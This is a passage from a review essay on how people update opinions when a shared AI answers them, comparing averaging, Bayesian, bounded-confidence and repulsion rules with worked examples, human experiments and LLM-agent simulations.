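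Suppose the threshold in the two-camp example is 0.25 and $\mu$ is 0.2. The AI's answer is 0.3 away from both camps, so both move away from it. Their distance from it grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, to 0.36 after the first and 0.43 after the second. In the third round it would exceed 0.5, so both camps reach the ends of the scale, while the AI still answers 0.5.

| Rule, with the AI answering 0.5 | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 10 | Long-run gap |
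|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, half the usual weight | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Discounting, no weight | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Biased assimilation, $b=0.5$ | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Biased assimilation, $b=1$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Biased assimilation, $b=2$ | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Repulsion beyond 0.25 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |

If the threshold is raised from 0.25 to 0.35, nobody is repelled and the camps merge as they do under plain averaging. The threshold therefore matters even more than the confidence bound, because a small change in it switches the outcome from the largest possible disagreement to complete agreement.

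Unequal camps can reverse the prediction again. Suppose 70% of people are at 0.2 and 30% are at 0.8, so the AI's first answer is 0.38. This answer attracts the larger camp and repels the smaller one. If the AI is frozen, the larger camp settles at 0.38 and the smaller one goes to 1, leaving a gap of 0.62. If the developer keeps retraining the AI, the smaller camp's move to 1 raises the AI's answer, and the larger camp follows. After 14 rounds, the answer is close enough to the smaller camp to attract it too, and everyone ends up at about 0.76, close to where the smaller camp started. If the split is 55% to 45%, the AI repels both camps and they go to the extremes.

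"Negative influence" can also refer to a different formula. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) distinguishes repelling from opposing dynamics. Under opposing dynamics, a person moves towards the mirror image of the source's opinion, so an answer of 0.7 moves them towards 0.3. The mirror image of 0.5 is 0.5, so in the two-camp example, people who oppose the AI in this sense would merge exactly as if they trusted it.

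### Experiments on repulsion

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen that tested repulsion directly. In the first, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed them one other person's opinion on an issue and asked for theirs again, which produced 617 exchanges.

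The students moved more towards the other opinion the further away it was. The fitted curve gives an average shift of about 5 points at a distance of 30 and about 13 points at a distance of 60. The 5-point shift is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.06 that people in the two-camp example move under plain averaging. Students who already agreed with the other person moved about 4 points away on average. The few shifts away from the other opinion came mainly at small distances, which is the reverse of what a repulsion model assumes.

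The second experiment tested whether dislike causes repulsion, with 100 students and 850 real-time interactions. In some interactions, participants learned that their partner had betrayed them in a cooperation game, had sent them an insulting message or studied a different subject. This made them like the partner less but hardly changed the direction of influence. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the control condition. In both conditions, about a third moved towards it and most did not move.

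These results are evidence against the idea that distance alone triggers repulsion. The evidence on dislike is weaker, because the average rating of the partner remained slightly above the midpoint after the manipulation. Takács and colleagues acknowledge that they may have reduced liking without producing real dislike.

The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from a field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site regularly, and offered a randomly chosen group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and opinion leaders on the other side.

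Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated shift was 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who could answer every question about the messages. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that effect was not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 0.12-point shift is 0.02 after a month of daily messages, whereas the repulsion rule above moves each camp by 0.06 in its first round.

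Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the change. Seeing more political messages may have been enough, whichever side they came from. The messages came from prominent figures, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, so Republicans may have been reacting to elites in general. They may also have found arguments against the messages, which would be closer to biased assimilation than to repulsion.

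Other researchers looked for backfire where theory says it should be common, and mostly failed to find it. Besides the death-penalty experiment, Guess and Coppock ran two others. The first, on gun control, involved 2,122 Americans and took place shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. About two thirds of them saw invented research findings for or against gun control, and the rest saw none. In the second, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects, separately for people with different starting opinions. Twenty-three were in the direction of the information, and the exception was small and not statistically significant. They also describe a replication that tested 36 versions of an earlier experiment on correcting false political beliefs and found backfire in only one.

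Such averages can hide people who move the other way. Guess and Coppock point out that their method could prove that backlash exists but could not rule it out. Opinions on specific gun policies hardly moved, so that experiment is better evidence against strong repulsion than for persuasion.

Large social media studies also give little support to a general repulsion rule. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 US election that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw more content from the other side, but none of eight attitude measures changed measurably. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* also found few boomerang effects. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month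 Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced hostility between parties. The Facebook experiment used news outlets as its sources, so a message's source may matter as much as its content.

### The case for keeping repulsion

The strongest argument for repulsion is that most of these tests left out group conflict. Takács and colleagues did so on purpose. Their participants were anonymous, knew nothing about each other's politics and could assume the other person was a fellow student. Social identity theories predict repulsion when people see the source as a member of a rival group, and anonymous exchanges on a computer may also suppress the emotions involved. A month of messages from political opponents comes closer to the conditions in which these theories predict repulsion than a few minutes in a laboratory.

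Earlier studies found that people moved away from a rival group's opinions, but in many of them participants also saw more extreme opinions from their own group. Someone whose opinion is 0.2, and who hears 0.1 from their own group and 0.8 from a rival group, will move below 0.2 if they average their opinion only with their own group's. An observer who recorded only the final opinion could mistake this for repulsion.

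Some evidence also suggests that influence weakens at large distances. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes experiments in which opinion change rises with distance up to a point and then falls, whereas the relationship was nearly linear in the first Groningen experiment. A falling curve supports discounting or a gradual confidence bound, but it would have to fall below zero to support repulsion.

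Even movement away from a message can have a cause other than repulsion. Starnini and colleagues describe directional updating, in which any message against a proposal makes people more opposed to it, however mild the message is. A person at 0.2 who hears an answer of 0.4 becomes more opposed, as they would under repulsion. An answer of 0.6, which favors the proposal, distinguishes the two mechanisms, because directional updating raises the person's opinion and repulsion lowers it. An experiment that uses only answers between the person's opinion and the midpoint can't distinguish them.

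### Whether an AI counts as a rival

If distance between opinions alone caused repulsion, an AI would repel people as much as a person would. If group membership causes it, an AI's effect depends on whether users think it belongs to a side. An AI without a political label resembles the anonymous source in Groningen, which people moved towards. An AI that users associate with their opponents would be more like the Twitter account, although that account only passed on what people had written.

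The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, described earlier, is of limited use here because a sycophantic chatbot leans towards its user and so hardly tests how people react to a rival. A direct test would give members of both parties the same answer and randomly vary the political label on the AI. Under discounting, people would move less towards the answer when the AI has the rival party's label, whereas under repulsion they would move away from it.

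The camps may also view the AI differently. Suppose only the upper camp sees it as a rival and always moves away from it by 20% of the distance, while the lower camp follows it with a reliance of 0.2. In the first round the camps move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.26 and 0.86. The gap is still 0.6, but both camps have moved up, which raises the average on which the developer retrains the AI. After four rounds the upper camp is at 1. The lower camp keeps following the AI's rising answer, and in the long run everyone is at 1.

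If the AI were frozen, the lower camp would stop at 0.5, leaving a lasting gap of 0.5. With retraining, both camps instead converge on the position of the camp that distrusts the AI. Repulsion in only one group can therefore change where a population ends up without leaving it polarized.

How often people see members of each group can also matter. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models two parties of roughly equal size. In one case it describes, people agree if they observe a representative sample of everyone, but they may polarize if they see members of the other party more often than their own. In a model with group-based repulsion, an AI trained mostly on one camp's text could have this effect on the other camp.

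### When polarization depends on repulsion alone

A modeller can test how much repulsion widens the gap between two camps by giving distant or disliked sources a weight of zero and leaving everything else unchanged. With a threshold of 0.25, the camps then stay at 0.2 and 0.8 instead of moving to 0 and 1. All the growth in the gap therefore came from repulsion, and the prediction is only as well supported as the evidence that users of this AI would move away from it.

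Other models still polarize after this change. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, people form opinions from a small number of arguments and prefer to talk to those who resemble them. Simulated groups of 20 could split into opposing camps without any negative influence, because people kept hearing new arguments for the side they already favoured. A personal AI that supplies its user with such arguments could have the same effect. Dandekar and colleagues similarly found that a recommender system polarized even users who accepted recommendations without bias if it always suggested the item most relevant to them. Two other algorithms, which started from a random item the user already liked, polarized only biased users.

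If polarization does depend on repulsion, it also depends on how many people are repelled. Suppose that in each camp of the two-camp example, some people always move away from the AI, some always move towards it, and the rest never move. Those who move away end up at the extremes, and those who move towards it end up at 0.5. The gap between the camps' average opinions then grows in the long run only if those who move away outnumber those who move towards the AI by more than three to two. Even when participants in the second Groningen experiment had reason to dislike their partner, shifts towards the partner's opinion outnumbered shifts away from it by nearly four to one.

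## Language models used in place of a human updating rule

Some researchers have a language model play each person instead of choosing a formula for belief updating. The prompt gives the model an initial view and often a name, age and political leaning. The model then reads what other simulated people, or agents, have written and writes a new statement of its view. Another model usually converts each statement into a number. The language model and the prompt together determine the updating rule.

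The main attraction of using a language model is that beliefs are expressed in words, so an agent can respond to an argument as well as to a position. The modeller also doesn't have to justify an updating formula. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models given detailed backstories reproduced how subgroups of people answer questions. But it also cites findings that model opinions differ from those of many US demographic groups, and that agents told to argue for a perspective drift towards the model's own biases.

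Replacing the updating formula with a language model does not remove the assumptions about how people change their beliefs. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. An agent that accepts an argument moves one step towards the speaker on a seven-point scale, and an agent that rejects it moves one step away. The researchers' protocol, not the language model, imposes this step away, which is called repulsive influence. People who reject an argument often keep their opinion, as most participants did in the second Groningen experiment.

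### A hundred agents and one authority

Qiu and colleagues, whose Bayesian model predicts lock-in when mutual trust is high enough, also simulated the loop with language models. Qiu and colleagues used 100 agents and an "authority", all played by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Each round has three steps:

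1. The authority reads an agent's belief along with beliefs from the rest of the group, and replies with the one it finds most convincing.
2. The agent reads the reply and restates its own belief in under ten words. Its prompt describes the authority as an expert and says how much the agent trusts it.
3. A larger model, GPT-4.1, places every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, they started in two clusters with a mean close to 0.5, much like the two-camp example. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

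Plain averaging would have left the Ginsburg agents near 0.5, so something else must have moved them to one end. It may have been the prompt, which requires agents to "take a unambiguous stance". It may also have been the authority, which picks an existing belief instead of averaging and could keep picking whichever belief is already popular. In that case, the shift would be a real effect of the loop. Finally, GPT-4.1-nano may lean towards one side of each topic, in which case the agents would have ended up there anyway.

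An earlier version of the simulation narrows down the possible causes a little. Its agents updated their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and only the authority was a language model. The average belief that Barack Obama is a good president rose from 0.5 to 0.89. Role-playing agents can't have caused this rise, but it could have come from a leaning in the authority or from a small chance imbalance that was amplified. Repeating the run would help to distinguish these two causes, because chance would move beliefs towards 0 in some populations and towards 1 in others, while a leaning would move them in the same direction every time.

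The choice of model probably matters too. Qiu and colleagues note that some agents retreated to hedged positions, and that the language model affected how often this happened. They are also inconsistent about which model played the authority, naming GPT-4.1-nano in the main text and Llama-3.1-8B in an appendix.

The researchers also reported a design that failed. In it, 100 simulated users consulted a tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements, and any statement that fell below the hundredth place was deleted. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list. This lock-in was an artefact of the cutoff, since it vanished when the researchers stopped truncating the list, and they discarded the design.

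The simulation that Qiu and colleagues kept shows diversity loss, but it can't show lock-in in the full sense because the agents never receive new evidence that could change their minds. The researchers say future simulations should add such evidence.

### A pull towards the model's own opinion

Anchored averaging is a simple way to represent a language model's leaning. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) discusses He and colleagues' finding that language-model agents largely follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but finds that this holds only for some model families. In others, agents behave as if anchored to an opinion other than the one they started with, and they can move outside the range of all the starting opinions.

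Suppose each person in the two-camp example is a language-model agent with a hidden anchor at 0.9. In each round, the agent gives weight 0.05 to this anchor, 0.2 to the AI's answer and 0.75 to its own current opinion. Without an AI, the agent adds the 0.2 to the weight on its current opinion.

| Run | Gap after round 10 | Mean after round 10 | Long-run opinion of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
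| AI frozen at 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| AI retrained every round | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.9 |

In the retrained run, two camps merge at an extreme, as in the Ginsburg result. The agents end at 0.9, compared with 0.58 when the AI is frozen, but they also reach 0.9 with no AI. Comparing the retrained run only with the frozen one would therefore wrongly attribute the difference to retraining. The retrained AI brings the camps together faster but doesn't change where they meet. The same could be true of the result in the paper by Qiu and colleagues, whose main text reports neither a run with a frozen authority nor one without an authority.

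### Agreement, and what the agents agree on

Other simulations suggest that such leanings are strong. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ten GPT-3.5 agents exchange tweets in pairs over 100 steps. The 15 topics all had a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. On a scale from -2 to 2, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from 1.49 to about 0.6, and the agents mostly moved towards the truth. When all the agents started out fully convinced that global warming is a hoax, they finished at an average of -1.3, on the side of the scale that rejects the claim.

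Opinions fragmented only when the researchers prompted the agents to show confirmation bias. The strongest prompt read, "You will only believe information that supports your beliefs". With that prompt, the final standard deviation of opinions was between 1.24 and 1.52, depending on how the researchers worded the topic, so the agents kept most or all of their original disagreement. Chuang and colleagues say this replicates what classical models predict from confirmation bias. It is weak support for those models, because an agent that follows the instruction must ignore opposing views, just as it would under a confidence bound.

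In a control, agents stated their opinions repeatedly without hearing anyone else. Their opinions also drifted towards the truth, which suggests that much of the consensus came from GPT-3.5 and not from the conversations.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran networks of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds on topics with no correct answer, such as veganism and remote work. The agents usually agreed in the end, but their starting opinions were almost no help in predicting what they would agree on. A plain averaging rule correctly predicted whether the group would end up for, neutral or against in 32% of cases, about the same as guessing. Groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

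Plain averaging did predict how fast the agents agreed, since disagreement halved at roughly the rate that follows from the network and its weights. A good fit to the speed of convergence is therefore not evidence that a model predicts the right final opinions. Some of the agreement also came from the prompts, which told agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 60% or 80%. When these numbers were removed from the prompts, the final standard deviation doubled from 0.083 to 0.165.

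Chuang and colleagues found a drift towards truth, but not all language models show it. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) directly measured the updating rule of eight small open models. He gave each model a prior belief and another agent's opinion, each set to one of seven values, and recorded the new belief for every combination. He made 73,080 measurements in all, using 45 claims, four ways of wording the message and a control with no message. In simulations based on these measurements, four of the eight models produced groups that came to believe false claims, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

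Dhayalkar also reports that between 5% and 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's opinion. He calls this repulsion, but the figure is hard to interpret because a model whose stated belief tends to rise anyway will seem to be repelled by any agent with a lower opinion. A related measure is the share of updates that landed outside the interval between the two opinions. This share was 22–68% across models, but 4–38% when he counted only updates that went against the model's drift in the control.

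### Networks that polarize

In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents split into two camps without being told to be biased. The main simulations used 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents that could choose whether to keep talking to the same agent or meet a new one. About 40% started out neutral. By the end, 22.5% were neutral on party preference, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. Agents also talked increasingly to others on their own side.

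The agents ended up in two camps only when they chose their own contacts. On random or fixed networks, one camp came to dominate. A shared AI is more like those networks, since everyone hears it and nobody can swap it for a more agreeable one. The two camps here and the single cluster in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues therefore do not necessarily conflict.

The model's leaning also affected this simulation. When Piao and colleagues paired agents who already agreed with each other, right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides, but left-leaning agents never did. The researchers then had agents check their statements for consistency with their assigned opinions and rewrite any that failed. The camps became balanced, and the researchers conclude that interaction, not the model's bias, causes the polarization. But the check also makes agents less likely to change their views, which alters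 the updating rule and makes it easier for both camps to persist.

Piao and colleagues measure polarization as the average distance from neutral, so a population that unanimously holds one extreme view gets the same maximum score as one split between two opposite extremes. They also count in the simulation's favour that contact with opponents sometimes made agents more extreme, as in the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues. Most experiments with people have failed to find that effect, so agents that show it regularly may be less realistic. Piao and colleagues say that the match with human behaviour still needs testing and that their results on ways to reduce polarization are only hypotheses.

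### Ten percent who never move

In many models of human opinion, a committed minority can change the majority's opinion. Dhayalkar tested this with 10,000 agents over 30 rounds, using the rules he had fitted to the eight language models because running the models would have cost too much. When 10% of agents held their opinion fixed at 0.95, the average opinion moved by at most 0.15. Under plain averaging, with each of the other agents moving halfway towards one random contact's opinion per round, the same minority would raise the others' average opinion from 0.3 to about 0.81.

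The stubborn agents seemed to prevent agreement. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. However, Dhayalkar counts a run as consensus only if the standard deviation of opinions is below 0.12. If the stubborn agents are included in that calculation, a population in which the other 90% agree perfectly on 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.135 and fails the test. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Llama-3.1-8B went from 100% to 0% even though its groups end up with high opinions on true claims, close to those of the stubborn agents. Reporting the spread of opinions among the other agents alone would show how much they disagreed.

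Dhayalkar concludes that the network hardly matters, which seems to contradict Piao and colleagues. Cau and colleagues also found that opposing opinions survive better when like-minded agents are connected to each other. But unlike the other studies, Dhayalkar varied how well connected the network was, using standard random networks that don't group agents by opinion. Little can be inferred from his result about networks in which people mostly hear their own side.

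### What to check in such a simulation

The first thing to check is whether a study reports results from several base models. In Dhayalkar's live groups of 12 agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Giving agents different personas is not a substitute for using different models. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 48 agents that judged medical statements. Labelling agents as chemists or mathematicians hardly changed how much they agreed, but mixing in models with different specialist training changed it a lot. If a hundred personas on one model lose diversity, this may therefore be partly because they differed little at the start.

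It also matters whether a study tested reworded prompts, because wording can change the result. With the same network and starting opinions, Dhayalkar's simulated Qwen2.5-3B groups finished at 0.30 when messages sounded assertive and at 0.61 when they sounded hesitant. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language models, found that about half of the prompts steered agents towards a result. That figure is rough, because language models judged the prompts and agreed only moderately with human raters. In the audit's rerun of a fake news study whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, deleting that instruction cut the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. The obvious test for the simulation by Qiu and colleagues is to delete the demand for an unambiguous stance and to try each topic with the opposite wording.

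A baseline run shows how the agents' beliefs change without interaction. Supporting a claim about the human-AI loop also requires a run with a frozen AI, as it does under an averaging rule.

Comparison with human data is the hardest check to pass. *The PIMMUR Principles* found that only about 36% of the simulations it could assess on this point used real human data as their reference. Agreement with a classical model doesn't validate a simulation, because the classical model may also be wrong about people. Another problem is that language models' training data includes social science. When the audit gave six recent models the instructions from these studies, they identified the experiment's purpose 65% of the time, so an agent may reproduce a textbook finding because it recognizes the setup. An earlier check with older models and fewer papers gave 51%, which suggests that more capable models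 won't solve the problem.

The most direct test of the updating rule is to compare how far language-model agents and people move after a single exchange. A researcher can give the agents the issues, starting opinions and distances from the first Groningen experiment and see whether they move as far as the students did. If the agents move 15 points towards an opinion 30 points away, instead of about 5, the simulation will exaggerate how fast people converge, even if every message reads as though a person wrote it.

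## Using experiments to choose between the rules

In the two-camp example, a person at 0.2 hears the AI answer 0.5 and moves to 0.26. Plain and anchored averaging both predict this move if reliance is 0.2, and so does Bayesian updating if the person's opinion has a precision of 4 and the AI's answer has a precision of 1. Bounded confidence also predicts it if the person moves a fifth of the way towards any answer within 0.35 of their opinion. Biased assimilation fits too, with a bias of $b=0.5$ and a weight of about 0.8 on the current opinion. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data can be used to estimate a parameter in each rule but not to tell which rule is right.

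In one common case, the Bayesian and DeGroot rules give the same first estimate. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) points out that when all the uncertainty is normally distributed, the Bayesian estimate is initially a weighted average. The DeGroot model keeps using the same weights in every later round, while a Bayesian would revise them. An experimenter therefore has to observe later estimates to tell the two rules apart.

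### Designs that separate the rules

The table shows the belief each rule predicts for the person in the example after one change to the experiment. All the rules use the values that gave 0.26 above.

| Rule | First answer is 0.9 | Second answer of 0.5, from the same evidence | Second answer of 0.5, from new evidence | First answer is 0.5, but the person starts with a precision of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
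| Plain averaging | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Anchored averaging | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Naive Bayesian | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Informed Bayesian | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Bounded confidence, bound 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Experimenters can test for bounded confidence by varying the distance between a person's belief and the answer they receive, because only that rule leaves a person who starts at 0.2 unmoved by an answer of 0.9. However, a Bayesian may take a very distant answer as a sign that the source is unreliable and give it less weight, which makes the two rules harder to tell apart. The experimenter therefore also needs to ask participants how reliable they think the source is.

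An experiment can identify informed Bayesians by telling participants how a second AI was trained. Half of the participants could learn that it was trained on the same data as the first AI, and the other half that it was trained on different data. Informed Bayesians update on the second AI's answer only if its data was different. People who follow any other rule in the table, including naive Bayesians, react the same way in both cases. Measuring participants' initial confidence distinguishes both kinds of Bayesian from people who use fixed weights.

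Plain averaging and naive Bayesian updating are hard to tell apart after a single repetition, because their predictions differ by only 0.008. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, an experiment would need about 1,200 people to detect that difference reliably. After ten answers, the predictions are 0.47 and 0.41, and fewer than 30 people are enough. Both estimates treat the first-round weights as known, so a real experiment would need more people. Even so, adding rounds helps more than adding participants.

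Researchers could also fit one general formula instead of testing the rules in pairs. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, build such a formula from four components: a pull towards the message, a weight that falls with distance, a push away from the message, and reinforcement, in which any favourable message makes a person more favourable. They also observe that researchers have rarely checked the exact form of opinion-dynamics rules against data. Which components an experiment can detect depends on the messages it uses. For example, a neutral message produces no reinforcement, so an experiment in which the AI always answers 0.5 could not detect that component.

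### People learning from other people in networks

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, designed networks of seven people to tell averaging from Bayesian updating. Their participants were 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The experimenters showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones and the other with the colours reversed. They then picked one bag at random, and each participant received a private signal that identified it correctly with probability 5/7. Everyone guessed which bag it was, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Participants had a map of the network and a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses, so forgetting can't explain the results.

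People could report only a colour, so averaging here means following the majority of the latest guesses. Under both rules, people should follow their own signal in the first round and the majority of the guesses they have seen in the second. These rounds therefore can't show which rule people use, so the researchers used the second one to measure mistakes. About 13% of guesses there differed from what both rules prescribe.

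The rules make different predictions from the third round onward. Suppose all of Ben's neighbours are also Anna's neighbours. Anna can infer Ben's signal from his first guess, but after that he is only reacting to people she can also see, so a Bayesian in her position would ignore his later guesses. The villagers responded to such guesses in 93% of cases and the students in 61%.

Another test uses groups whose members have more links to each other than to outsiders. Once everyone in such a group agrees, people who follow the majority never change their minds, even if they are wrong. In cases where Bayesians would have abandoned a wrong consensus, the villagers' groups kept it 95% of the time and the students' groups 30% of the time.

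Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a range from zero to about 35% for the villagers and from about 14% to 86% for the students. The difference between the two populations is not quite statistically significant. The behaviour of the stuck groups is stronger evidence that the populations differ.

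The participants in these games also probably did not work out the full Bayesian answer. The original paper included a condition for when a Bayesian should copy a better-informed neighbour. Four years later, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, showed with two counterexamples that the condition was too weak. The correction does not change the experimental results, but a rule that researchers can so easily get wrong is unlikely to describe how people reason.

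The same three researchers ran a larger version of the game, with 18 people guessing together, in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026). Neither rule fitted what people did, and neither did a mixture of Bayesians and averagers or averaging with extra weight on one's own guess. Participants in a local minority stuck to their first guess too often, though less so when the majority against them was large. Participants also copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. These results cast doubt on the 10% and 50% estimates, which assume that everyone follows one of the two rules.

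One variation in this experiment resembles a shared AI. In one network, a central participant was linked to everyone else. Giving this person no private signal, and telling everyone so, eliminated more than 70% of the errors that central participants had previously made when they started in the minority. The others also copied the central person more often. People may give more weight to a central source if they believe it only passes on what others know. However, the source was a person, and many users may not think of an AI as only passing on what others know.

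Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, tested whether people adjust for evidence that their neighbours share. They put participants in groups of seven and varied how much they knew about the network. Under plain averaging, this knowledge should make no difference, but it changed the share of correct guesses. Participants gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though their correction was cruder than a Bayesian's.

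Averaging still matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian rule did, but it was no better at predicting the beliefs on which groups agreed. Each rule predicted only 25–30% of those beliefs correctly. This matters for models of the human-AI loop because they are used mainly to predict long-run outcomes.

Network size also seems to matter. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an experiment with networks of three people that was consistent with Bayesian updating. In another experiment, with four people who could pass on exact numbers, participants counted repeated information twice. The tasks also differed, so size may not be the only cause, but keeping track of who has heard what gets harder as a network grows.

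### Confidence and the accuracy of groups

Most opinion models leave out how sure people are. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) measured how opinions and confidence changed depending on how far apart two people's opinions were. It then ran 300-round simulations starting from the experimental opinions. Some simulated groups converged on the view of a large cluster of unsure people, and others on the view of a few very confident ones. A rule that includes only opinions could not distinguish these groups. The experiment supports the effect of confidence on a single exchange, but the long-run outcomes were only simulated.

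A change in a group's diversity reveals less about the rule. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) describes a 2011 experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues in which people saw their peers' earlier estimates and could revise their own. Under every rule in the table above, the spread of estimates falls in such an experiment if the estimates lie within the confidence bound. The size of the fall measures how much people influence each other, but it doesn't show which rule they follow.

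Accuracy is more informative if researchers also measure confidence. Suppose the true value in the two-camp example is 0.8. With equal reliance, the average opinion stays at 0.5. Now suppose the people at 0.2 are unsure and have a reliance of 0.4, while those at 0.8 are sure and have a reliance of 0.1. The camps move to 0.32 and 0.77, and the average rises to 0.545, closer to the true value. A more accurate average suggests that people with worse information move further, which equal reliance cannot reproduce.

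People also differ in how they respond to summaries of opinion, which are close to what a shared AI provides. *A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”* reports that in three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths, a Bayesian model best predicted people's responses to aggregated opinions overall, but simpler rules described a substantial share of participants better.

### People learning from an AI

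*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes the experiment that comes closest to running the loop with real people. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, so this AI exaggerated the bias in its training data, unlike the AI in the two-camp example.

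Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, while participants who saw another person's answers switched in 11%. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels. The switching rate was 17% when they presented the AI's answers as a person's, and 32% when they presented a person's answers as an AI's. Much of the difference came from whether people thought the answers were from an AI or a person.

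Participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's, changed too. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50% at baseline to 61% in the last block of trials. Participants judged new faces each time, so they must have learned a general tendency from the AI. The comparison group that learned from other people showed no such drift.

The drift also limits how strong an anchor can be in this task. By the last block, participants had covered about three quarters of the distance between their baseline and the AI's 65%. A permanent pull towards the baseline would have stopped them earlier if its weight were more than a third of the weight on the AI. The anchor in the two-camp example has four times the weight of the AI, so it would be far too strong here. But people have little reason to defend their first impression of a set of faces, so the result may not extend to political or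 moral opinions.

In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, then divided the weight between their own estimate and an algorithm's, which measures reliance directly. But participants chose the weight before they saw the algorithm's answer, so the experiment cannot test whether reliance falls as that answer gets further from their own. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points over 30 trials, a much smaller effect than with the faces. The influence measured in one task is therefore a poor predictor of influence in another.

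Participants also thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same. Surveys that ask people how much they rely on AI may therefore not measure its influence accurately.

#### Debates with a chatbot

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, reveals less about the updating rule than one might expect from a study of 266 people. The chatbots always started on the opposite side from the participant, while a control group read a written statement against their own view and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with a standard chatbot and 0.93 with a personalized one. These differences were not statistically significant. The finding that people barely changed their minds therefore means that a chatbot added little to the effect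 of a written argument, not that people ignored what they heard.

These averages also leave out the direction of the change. Participants and the standard chatbot started about 3.5 points apart. If everyone moved towards the chatbot, an average change of 0.87 points would imply a reliance of 0.25. If half moved towards it and half moved away by the same amount, the average size of the change would still be 0.87 points, but the net influence would be zero. An averaging rule and a mix of attraction and repulsion can therefore produce the same published number. Experiments like this would be much more useful to modellers if they reported signed changes for each starting distance.

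Jiang and colleagues also found that people changed their stance less often as the conversation went on. This fits Bayesians who become more certain, but it also fits plain averaging, because the chatbot was moving towards the participant's stance, which left a smaller difference between them.

#### Learning how far to trust an AI

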